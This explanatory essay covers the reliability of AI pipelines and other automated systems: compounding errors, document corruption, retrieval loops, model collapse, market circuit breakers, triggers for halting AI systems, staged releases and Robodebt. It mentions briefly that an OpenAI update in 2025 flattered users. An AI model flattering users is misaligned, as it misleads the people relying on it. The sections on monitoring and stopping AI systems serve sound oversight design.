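Errors tend to cluster in difficult documents. If 90% of letters cause no errors and the other 10% cause an error at one step in five, the average rate is still 2% per step. But about 90% of 50-step runs are then free of errors, compared with 36% if every step had an independent 2% chance of error. Nearly all the difficult letters go wrong, so the customers who send them fare worse than the average rate suggests.

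Some errors don't matter, and later steps can undo others. If the third call only has to choose among ten departments, many mistakes in the summary will not change its choice. If half of all errors are harmless or corrected later, 61% of 50-step runs still end correctly. Programmers can help more errors disappear by giving every step the original letter as well as the previous step's output. In the insurance example, the drafting call would then have had a second chance to get the date right.

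One error can also make the next more likely. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues described hallucinations that "snowball", in which a model gives a wrong answer and then invents false claims to justify it. Sinha and colleagues tested a version of this by giving models a list of words, each with a number attached, and having them keep a running total as one word arrived per turn. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were free of errors. The researchers then replaced some of the earlier answers in the record with wrong ones, and the more they replaced, the less accurate the models were at turn 100.

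This effect begins only after a run's first error, so it makes bad runs worse without changing the share of runs with no errors. Models that reason at length before answering did not show it. A pipeline can limit it by not passing along the record of earlier calls.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) compared the constant-error formula with two other curves, using nine mostly older models on four tasks. The formula fitted best in 28 of the 36 model-task combinations, although on long runs average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The paper's projections for real work are not reliable. Mittal reports an average step accuracy of 61% and projects that 42% of eight-step tasks will succeed, but the formula gives 2% at that accuracy.

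### What happens to a document after twenty edits

The most informative experiment on current kinds of work is Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. The Microsoft researchers collected real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation, and wrote pairs of editing instructions, the second of which reverses the first. For example, one edit splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the next merges them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Each model made 20 edits in a fixed sequence and started a new session for each one. The models also had no tools in the main test, so it was a non-agentic pipeline.

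By the end, the three best of the 19 models had lost an average of 25% of a document's content, and the average loss across all the models was 50%. About 80% of the damage came from large failures, in which a single pair of edits lost at least 10 percentage points. The formula can therefore be checked by using the failure rate in the first pair of edits to predict how many runs will have at least one large failure within ten pairs.

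| Model | Content left after 20 edits | Runs with a large failure in the first 2 edits | Within 20 edits | The formula's prediction for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9% | 6.5% | 38.1% | 49% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 73.1% | 13.7% | 49.7% | 77% |
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5% | 13.9% | 55.2% | 78% |

The formula predicts too many failures for all three models, probably because failures cluster in documents and edits that are much harder than others. Most of the models could edit Python code with almost no loss, but even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields. Longer documents also lost more content. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 kept 91% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) but only 60% in those of about 10,000.

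Large failures are easier to catch than small ones. A short program that totals the ledger before and after each edit would detect a missing file at once. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the experiment as a stress test and says that products in use can reduce the losses with checks and specialised tools. The researchers tried only a basic set of tools, which made the results slightly worse. Newer models probably do better, since GPT-4o kept 15% of the content and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, kept 72%.

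Repeated rewriting can also change facts gradually. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate texts from English into another language and back 100 times. In one original news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After 100 rounds through Thai, the story was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock, which had caused an explosion. Chains through French lost far less information. Stricter instructions and less randomness in the model's choice of words both helped. With almost no randomness, the facts stopped changing after about two rounds, as one would expect, because once a text comes back unchanged, later rounds will repeat the same result.

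### Checkers that share the model's blind spots

The 80% figure for the checker assumes that it is equally likely to catch every error. Suppose instead that it shares the first model's blind spots for half of the errors, so that it catches none of those and 80% of the rest. The error rate per step then falls from 2% to only 1.2%, and 55% of 50-step runs are free of errors, rather than 82%. Adding a second checker with the same blind spots raises this to 59%, and no number of such checkers could raise it above 61%. With two checkers that were independent of the model and of each other, 96% of runs would be free of errors.

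In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured how the benefit of checking depends on the similarity between the checker and the model it checks, using 37 models from seven families and nine sets of problems. They defined the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model is right 70% of the time and 85% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different family. Gains also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Better problem-solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers if these came from themselves or their own family.

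*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that a larger checker did not help in some cases, such as when the answers came from strong models. A checker from another company should help more, but it will still miss some errors, since Kim and colleagues found that different companies' models often make the same mistakes.

Models miss some errors because of how programmers present the text to them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output although they correct the same error when a user supplies it. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Programmers can therefore catch some of these errors with one extra call that presents the text to the model as someone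 else's. This won't help with facts the model has wrong in the first place.

### How a false statement can become its own evidence

Retrieval is a common way to supply a model with facts it lacks. A program searches the web or a company's files, adds the passages it finds to the model's input and instructs the model to answer from them, usually with citations. This makes many answers more accurate and easier to check. But it also lets errors return to the system through the documents, in these steps:

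1. A model writes that a certain medicine is safe to take with alcohol, which is false.
2. A website publishes the statement in an article.
3. A search engine adds the article to its index.
4. Someone asks a chatbot about the medicine, and its search tool retrieves the article.
5. The chatbot repeats the statement and cites the article as support.
6. Another writer relies on the chatbot's answer, and a second article now seems to confirm the first.

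Once a false statement appears in two articles, even a careful reader who looks for two sources will find them. Both articles have the same origin, so this is a common-mode failure among sources that the reader takes to be independent. The statement keeps spreading only if its propagation ratio is above 1, meaning that each false article leads to more than one new article that search tools retrieve.

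Something close to this loop happened with Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above its search results, in 2024. In May, they advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. Journalists wrote about the mistake, and one made and ate such a pizza. In June, The Verge reported that AI Overviews, when asked how much glue to use, gave an amount and cited that journalist's article. Within weeks, the error had led to an article that AI Overviews used to support it, though the main harm was to Google's reputation.

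Errors in health advice are more dangerous. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites a 2026 press investigation by Gregory, which found misleading health advice in Google's AI Overviews that put users at risk of harm. One faulty system could reach more than 2 billion users, according to a Google figure given in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). We don't know how many of them saw bad advice or acted on it, or how much harm it has done. It is also unclear whether any of the bad advice came from machine-written pages.

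### Whether search systems favour machine-written text

The marketing firm Graphite estimates that about half of new online articles are mainly AI-generated, a share that has stayed level for more than a year, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). But an earlier Graphite study found that people had written 86% of the articles that appeared in Google Search and 82% of those that appeared in ChatGPT and Perplexity, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026). Machine-written articles also tended to rank lower when they did appear. By these figures, search tools filter out much of the machine-written text.

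Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four AI search services 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran a detector on the text of the cited sources. The detector classified about 16% of the sources as machine-written, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. The true share may be higher, because the detector missed about a third of a sample of articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written.

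In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) found a much higher figure for ChatGPT, 42.7% in June 2026, up from 38.9% in January. They used a different detector and counted partly machine-written pages. Most of their questions also asked for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, and marketers have an incentive to answer such questions with cheap articles. Their figures therefore don't contradict the lower one.

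Machine-written texts can make up a large share of a search tool's citations even if the tool doesn't prefer them. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested for a preference directly. It compared 13 retrievers, the programs that choose which passages to return, on 14 collections of human-written passages and a language model's rewrites of them with the same meaning. The five retrievers trained mainly on examples that people had marked as relevant to a query favoured the machine's version in nearly every comparison. The other eight had mixed preferences.

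The researchers then trained three of those eight on relevance examples, and all three shifted towards machine-written text. This is probably because the passages people mark as relevant tend to have more predictable wording, as machine-written text does, so the retriever learns to treat that style as a sign of relevance. But predictable wording was only very weakly linked to a passage's score, so it can't be the whole explanation. Engineers can reduce the bias by balancing the training examples or removing the part of the retriever's calculation that reflects style.

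Studies of finished products report conflicting results. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit by Kakimov and colleagues that used queries about health, money and similar matters. In that audit, AI Overviews cited machine-written pages more often than human-written ones, even when both had the same search rank. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the sites cited were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results. Both findings could be true, since a credible site can publish machine-written text.

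Druck and Smith, who work for Graphite, found no general preference for machine-written pages after controlling for quality. But models cited 38.9% of pages based on their own answers, compared with 9.4% of other machine-written pages and 7.4% of human-written ones. After the researchers adjusted for eight measures of quality, being based on the model's own answer still added about 26 percentage points to a page's citation rate.

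The researchers also simulated the loop. In each round, a model answered a question ten times from retrieved pages, and the researchers turned one answer into an article that was available in the next round. The ten answers ended up essentially the same in 79.6% of 1,528 simulations. These simulations included two harsher versions that replaced the original pages outright. When the question was about the best Twitch streamers, the answers converged on different names in different runs, so the consensus depended partly on chance.

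These simulations measured variety, not truth, so a model could have converged on a good answer. They also added no new human-written articles, which would have slowed the convergence. But they show that a single page can have disproportionate influence if it resembles what the model would have written, and this would apply to a false page too.

Deliberately harmful pages are a separate problem that language models can help with. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) planted such pages in a collection. A traditional word-matching method let about 19% of the harmful content through, while rankers based on language models suppressed more of it.

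### Training new models on old models' output

Machine-written text can also return to a model through its training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. Rare material disappeared first. Later models wrote nonsense, and the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits.

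Druck and Smith explain the mechanism with a fair die that is rolled ten times and then replaced by a new die whose odds match the results. Ten rolls miss at least one face about 73% of the time, and a missed face has zero probability on the new die, so it can never come back. Repeating the process can eliminate more faces. A training set is far larger than ten rolls, but many of its facts appear only once or twice and can be lost in the same way.

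Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't normally throw the old data away. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new data to the old, using a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation replaces the data, the errors add up, and the test error after *n* generations is *n* times what it was after the first. If the data accumulate, the *n*th batch is only 1/*n* of the total, so its noise adds 1/*n*² as much to the error. The total is then at most

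1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... ≈ 1.64

times the first generation's error, however many generations follow. After ten generations the error is 10 times the original with replacement and about 1.55 times with accumulation.

Later work mostly supports the reply. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable if developers train only on machine-written data, and that accumulating real data can reduce it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a similar result, in a simplified case, about replacing real data with machine-written data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data makes a fundamental difference. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, and suggests that each generation may need fresh real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little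 as 0.1% machine-written data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that the error stays below a fixed limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues showed that it may stop falling. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a model doing much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model that meets that definition, or stops improving, could still be useful.

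The practical problem is telling machine-written data from human-written data. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known remedies assume the developer controls the whole loop, knows which model wrote the text or has reliable labels, and that none of these assumptions holds for text collected from the web. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a training method that needs less information. It ignores words the model already predicts with high confidence, and the paper reports that models could tolerate over 2.3 times as much machine-written data before collapse began.

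Model collapse is also slower than a flash crash or a blackout. A model already in use doesn't get worse when its successor does, and a developer who finds that a new version is worse can keep the old one. Developers are less likely to catch the loss of rare information, such as the symptoms of a rare disease, because the loss would barely change the score on an ordinary test.

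## Circuit breakers, kill switches and deliberate slack

A developer who keeps the old version of a model can go back to it if the new one turns out worse. This is one of several kinds of safeguard that people tend to call kill switches. They differ in what they have to measure, who triggers them and what happens to the people who rely on the service.

| Safeguard | What it must measure | Who sets it off | What users get meanwhile |
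|---|---|---|---|
| Pause (circuit breaker) | A quantity with a known normal range, such as a price | Software, automatically | No service for a set time |
| Stop (kill switch) | Signs of a malfunction | A person with authority, or software | No service until someone restarts it |
| Cap (position or rate limit) | A running total or a rate | Software, automatically | Normal service up to the limit |
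| Delay or buffer (slack) | Nothing | Nobody, because it is always there | A slower or dearer service every day |
| Containment (staged release, manual fallback) | Differences between users who have a change and users who don't | Engineers or operating staff | The old version, or slower work by hand |

Designers often neglect to plan what happens after a system is switched off. A bank that switches off a faulty fraud model can approve every card payment, refuse them all, or apply a crude rule such as approving anything under $100. If nobody has chosen one of these in advance, staff will hesitate to switch the model off, much as FirstEnergy's staff decided against restarting their control software during the 2003 blackout.

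### The rules in stock markets

Stock exchanges have the longest public record of using these devices. Two weeks after the Flash Crash, Schapiro's *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010) described a plan to pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved more than 10% in five minutes. American exchanges later replaced this with price bands, known as limit up-limit down.

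The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how the bands work. Software averages a share's price over the past five minutes and bars trades too far from that average. For most large companies the limit is 5%, so a share averaging $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the cheapest offer falls to the lower band, the share enters a "limit state" for 15 seconds. If nobody has bought or cancelled the offer by then, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The advantage over a simple pause, as FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* points out, is that trading can continue normally as soon as buyers appear.

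Shares entered a limit state 97,195 times in 2025. Only 10,763 of these (11%) led to a pause, so most of the sudden moves ended within seconds. The number of pauses rose from 8,787 the year before. The committee, made up of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, saw no need to adjust the bands. Its counts show how often the device operates, but not whether prices would have recovered without it.

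Market-wide halts now depend on the S&P 500. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes, as does a fall of 13%. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day.

Other rules apply to individual firms. The SEC's 2010 market access rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit limits or look mistaken. Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC charged with breaking it. European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders on every exchange. Cancelling orders doesn't undo trades already made, and if a faulty program keeps sending new orders, someone also has to disconnect it.

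### How pauses hindered pricing in August 2015

On 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China, and the price bands set off 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many shares in the baskets had not opened or were paused, so the firms could not tell what the funds were worth or hedge their purchases, and many stopped buying. Of two large funds that tracked the S&P 500, one fell 26% and the other about 8%.

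The falling fund prices then triggered more pauses, and some funds paused again soon after reopening. Each pause protected investors in one security but deprived traders of information they needed to price others. Perrow warned about this kind of interaction. It was partly foreseeable, since Schapiro had told Congress in 2010 that exchange-traded funds made up about 70% of the securities with cancelled trades. The exchanges later changed how they reopen a paused share, so that the permitted price range widens until buyers and sellers can agree on a price.

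### The rush before a halt

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016 and suspended it three days later. It differed from the American one mainly in the small gap between its thresholds.

| Market | First halt | Next threshold | Market closes for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2016 | 5%, for 15 minutes | 7% | 7% |
| United States | 7%, for 15 minutes | 13% | 20% |
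| South Korea | 8%, for 20 minutes | 15% | 20% |

On the breaker's first day, trading stopped when prices had fallen 5%. Within minutes of resuming, prices were down 7%, which closed the market for the day. On 7 January the same thing happened within half an hour of the opening. After the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. The regulator suspended the breaker on the evening of 7 January.

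Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing explain this rush in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). Their model has two groups of investors, and the more optimistic group borrows money to hold more shares. While trading is stopped, borrowers can't sell if bad news arrives, so they might be unable to repay. They therefore sell shares before the halt to reduce their borrowing. Only the pessimists are buying, so by the time the halt begins the price has dropped to what pessimists think the shares are worth. Investors who expect this drop sell earlier. In the model, the breaker lowers prices, makes them more volatile and increases the chance that they reach the threshold.

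In that model the market closes for the rest of the day. The effect should be weaker for a 15-minute halt, because less can happen to a borrower in that time. The American halts of March 2020 seem to fit this. The S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes, then resumed without the fall reaching 13%. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market and found no significant rush beforehand. But three of the four halts came within about five minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to develop, and the group was assessing its own industry's circuit breakers.

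On balance, this evidence supports breakers with short halts and wide gaps between thresholds. It doesn't establish how much they help, because nobody knows what prices would have done without them.

### South Korea's halts of 2026

On 6 November 2026, a circuit breaker halted trading on the KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, for the tenth time that year, three minutes after the market opened (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026). The seventh and eighth halts came on consecutive days, 28 and 29 July (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026, two articles with the same title). On both days investors were selling chip makers' shares because they doubted that spending on AI would pay off. A pause gives people time to notice a mistaken price, but these sellers had changed their minds about what the companies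 were worth.

Some of the selling was mechanical. In May, Korean firms launched funds that aim to double the daily return of a single share, either Samsung Electronics or SK hynix. Suppose investors put 100 million won into such a fund, and it borrows another 100 million to hold 200 million won of shares. If the shares fall 10%, they are worth 180 million, which leaves the investors with 80 million after the debt. To double the next day's return, the fund should hold 160 million won of shares, so it sells 20 million at the end of the day. When prices rise, it has to buy. *Leveraged chip ETFs under scrutiny in Korea* (2026) reports that these funds held 17.6 trillion won at their peak. If all of them worked as in the example, a 10% fall would have forced them to sell about 3.5 trillion won of shares.

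A 20-minute halt in the morning doesn't reduce these sales, because they depend on the whole day's fall, but a cap on investment in the funds can. The Bank of Korea warned in early July that the funds could amplify price swings (Lee, 2026, *BOK joins warnings over Samsung, SK hynix leveraged ETFs*). After the two halts in late July, the government planned to limit how much of a small investor's portfolio could be in such funds and to make trading them more expensive (The Straits Times, 2026, *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout*).

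Korea also has a narrower device, the sidecar, which pauses only program trading. The pause starts when index futures have been down at least 5% for a minute, and it lasts five minutes. According to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), it was triggered on two consecutive trading days in November. People can keep trading during the pause, so those who depend on the market lose much less than in a full halt.

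### Price bands at night

American exchanges were due to begin overnight trading on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Few people trade at night, so a single order can move a price a long way. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The exchanges calculate the bands once each evening from the official close and the last trade before 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of these two prices, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. Using both prices allows for news that arrives after the close.

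Suppose a share closes at $50 and drops to $44 by 7:45 p.m. after poor results. It can then trade overnight between $35.20 and $60. If a factory fire at 10 p.m. makes the share worth only $30, holders won't find buyers at the $35.20 minimum. Reaching either limit doesn't trigger a pause. The listing exchange can halt trading in the share, but trading then can't resume until the overnight session ends.

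Participants in an SEC discussion in September warned that the bands could leave shares trading at unrealistic prices (Clancy, 2026, *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*). Their concern is reasonable because the overnight bands stay fixed all night, while the daytime bands follow the price. But if the overnight bands also followed the price, a few mistaken orders at 3 a.m. could drag them down step by step. The SEC calls the arrangement a first step, and the exchanges will collect data before proposing permanent rules.

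### When a safety device causes the accident

Perrow argued that safety devices can cause accidents because they add parts that can interact with the rest of the system. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Computer networks can fail in a similar way. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for many sites, used a kill switch to turn off a rule in a testing tool. They had never used the switch on that type of rule, and doing so exposed an old bug. For about 25 minutes, errors affected customers responsible for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's traffic.

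Sagan extended Perrow's argument in a 2004 article on guards at nuclear plants. Backups can fail together or damage what they protect. People also take less care when they believe someone else is checking. Managers who trust a backup may run the system closer to its limits. Perrow's example was radar, which let ships travel faster in fog.

A small calculation shows how a backup can do harm. Suppose a plant has a dangerous fault once in ten years on average, and each safety device misses one fault in ten. Each device also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident in any year. With *N* independent devices, the chance of an accident in a year is about

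0.1 × 0.1ᴺ + 0.001*N*

The risk of an accident is 1.1% with one device, 0.30% with two and 0.31% with three. The second device is well worth having, but the third causes slightly more accidents than it prevents. If the devices share a weakness, even the second is worth less.

Engineers can answer that the harm depends on the device. A fuse responds to one thing, shares no parts with the appliance it protects and leaves the appliance off when it melts. The hardware locks on the Therac-25's predecessor were similarly simple. The chance that such a device causes an accident is far below one in a thousand, so the second term of the formula is almost zero. CrowdStrike's Falcon, at the other extreme, was a far more complicated safety program.

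This reply is right about most devices, but the grid relays of 2003 are an exception. They were fairly simple and worked separately, yet they spread the blackout because so many of them reacted alike. A designer therefore also has to consider what happens if every copy of the device operates at once. That is usually harmless for toaster fuses, but it may not be for a rule that makes every hospital switch off the same diagnostic model at the same moment.

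### What an AI system has instead of a price

A market circuit breaker works because everyone can see the price and agree that it has fallen by 7%. When a credit model wrongly refuses an applicant, its output looks the same as a correct refusal. A circuit breaker for the model therefore needs a trigger other than a single output.

The simplest signal for a circuit breaker to monitor is the rate of each kind of output. Suppose a model normally refuses 30% of 10,000 applicants a day. By chance, the number of refusals varies around 3,000 with a standard deviation of about 46. An alarm set three standard deviations above the mean, at about 3,137, would go off by chance roughly once in two years. If a credit bureau changes its records and refusals jump to 3,500, the alarm goes off on the first day. But suppose the model starts refusing everyone in a group of 100 sound applicants, 30 of whom it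 would have refused anyway. That adds only 70 refusals, so the alarm probably won't go off.

The lender could count refusals separately for smaller groups. With 500 such counts, chance alone would cause about five false alarms a week, and there would be more in practice because applicants also vary for other reasons. Staff who see that many false alarms soon stop treating alarms as urgent.

Engineers can also mix in test cases with known answers. If a model's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, 2,000 test cases a day will show about 80 errors instead of 40, far more than chance would explain. With only 50 test cases, the increase would be from about one error to two, which could easily be chance. This method misses errors that affect only cases unlike the test ones. Comparing two models' answers can also miss errors, because models often make the same mistakes.

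The most dependable trigger is often a count of what the system has done, such as payments made, policies cancelled or doses changed, because nobody has to know whether an output is right. If an insurer's program normally cancels 20 policies a day, a cap could stop it at 50 until a person approves more, even when a fault would otherwise have cancelled thousands. Knight's router could have had a similar cap on its total position, and nobody would have needed to understand the old code to set it.

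Caps and rate alarms quickly catch a surge of errors. They are much worse at catching a low, steady rate of errors that has been present since the first day, because their baseline already includes those errors. Audits of individual cases are the main protection against such errors, but they take longer to work than any circuit breaker.

When an alarm goes off, the operator can stop only the automatic part, as with the Korean sidecar. The model still sorts the letters, but a person has to approve each cancellation.

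### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard an output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The article also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is the error radiologists made in the mammogram experiment.

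The duty was to apply from August 2026, but the amendments passed that year postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas, such as credit scoring and the safety of electricity supply. For AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028.

The words "safe state" are the most useful part of the rule, because a system that just shuts off may be dangerous. A program controlling an infusion pump should probably hold the last safe dose and call a nurse. The article requires a way to stop the system but doesn't specify what measurement should prompt someone to use it. Knight, for example, had no rule about when to disconnect its router. The list of high-risk uses also omits trading algorithms, which have their own rules, and most of the routine office work that companies now give to language models.

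### Releasing changes in stages

In a staged release, engineers give a change to a few users, wait, and extend it to more if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped there, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Staged release works especially well for crashes because they are immediate and obvious.

A staged rollout can miss faults in language models because they are often rare or hard to notice. If an update gives dangerous advice to one user in 10,000, the first stage needs about 30,000 users for a 95% chance of including one case, and someone still has to notice it. OpenAI's 2025 update that flattered users had passed a trial with users. Other faults are slow to appear, and waiting between stages helps only if the wait is longer than the fault takes to appear. A new credit model, for example,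 may look fine for months until the first loans go bad.

Customers of an AI company can protect themselves by choosing a dated version of a model, which doesn't change until they switch to another. They can then test a new version on their own cases while the old one keeps working, though companies eventually retire old versions.

### What people do while the service is off

Stopping an AI system is only as safe as the fallback that takes over its work. Suppose an insurer's model handles all 5,000 letters that arrive each day, and the remaining staff can read 600. After a three-day outage, 13,200 letters are waiting. If the model can handle 6,000 a day when it returns, clearing the backlog takes nearly two weeks because new letters keep arriving. That delay is an inconvenience for an insurer but would be much worse for a hospital's urgent referrals. The staff would also need to remember how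 to do the work by hand.

Many companies plan to switch to a second provider instead. This works if the outage affects few customers. Suppose one provider handles 60% of all requests and another handles 40%, with room for a fifth more than its current load. If the larger one fails, the smaller can take on only requests equal to 8% of the total, and retries from the customers it can't serve may overload it too. The providers may also depend on the same company. On 18 November 2025, an oversized file for Cloudflare's bot-detection model crashed the company's traffic software, and people had trouble reaching both ChatGPT and Claude.

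Staff can test a fallback by using it. An office that works without its model one day a month keeps its staff in practice and learns how many people it would need without the model, although work is slower on those days.

### Why competition removes slack

Slack costs money every day, is useful only occasionally, and often protects someone other than the company that pays for it. Suppose spare capacity costs a provider $2 million a year and prevents an outage that would otherwise happen once in 20 years, costing the provider $20 million and its customers another $60 million. On average, the capacity saves the provider $1 million a year, half of what it costs, but saves the provider and its customers $4 million a year combined. A rival without the spare capacity can charge less and will probably look just as reliable for years.

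Customers can correct some of this by demanding compensation for outages, which makes the provider bear more of the loss. But they can't easily check how much spare capacity a provider has, and a provider that goes bankrupt pays nothing. A legal minimum on spare capacity deals with the problem more directly because no firm can then undercut its competitors by keeping less. Capital requirements do the same for banks.

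Removing slack is sometimes the right choice. American share trades took three business days to settle in 2010 and have taken one since May 2024. Exchanges now have less time to cancel absurd trades, but buyers and sellers also spend less time exposed to the risk that the other will fail.

Closing overnight was another form of slack, a daily pause that nobody had to trigger. It gave firms time to reconcile their accounts, test software and find the day's mistakes. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, reported in *Building the Roadmap to 24/7 Trading* (2026) that smaller trading venues already offered overnight trading and that it was growing. An exchange that stayed closed would have left that business to its rivals. Some exchanges can now open 23 hours a day, five days a week, which leaves them one hour a night for repairs.

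## Slow disasters: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In Australia and the Netherlands, government agencies using partly automated systems wrongly pursued tens or hundreds of thousands of people for debts, and went on doing so for years after the first warnings. This happened even though Perrow's chart lists welfare offices as complex but loosely coupled, which should leave people time to correct a fault before it does much damage. A welfare office has much more time for repairs than a stock exchange does, because if it underpays someone in March, it can find the mistake in May and send the difference in June.

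### How averaging produced false debts

Robodebt was a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed earnings for a whole year. The software divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and correctly claims a benefit for the second half. Averaged over the year, their income is A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also, simplifying the real rules slightly, that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

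| | True income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on the benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,300 |
| Benefit paid | A$7,150 | A$7,150 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Income averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same all year. Many people on benefits don't, as Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who reported to the later public inquiry, explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation). Averaging is especially likely to misstate students' incomes because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

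Staff had sometimes averaged incomes before 2015, but they looked into only about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for pay records. At its peak, the new scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. The government asked recipients to find the records themselves, for benefits going back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a public agency's summary of the inquiry. If someone did not reply or had lost the payslips, the government calculated the debt from their average income. The independent MP Andrew Wilkie (2026) described people "trying to prove their innocence against a system that assumed guilt". This reversed the burden of proof, since the law required the government to show that a debt existed.

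*Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report, estimates that Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

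### Who knew, and when

The first legal warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began, when staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention this. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In 2018 a law firm reached a similar conclusion in draft advice to the department, which never had the draft finalised.

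The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023, noted that the public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016 but the government continued it until November 2019. That month the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

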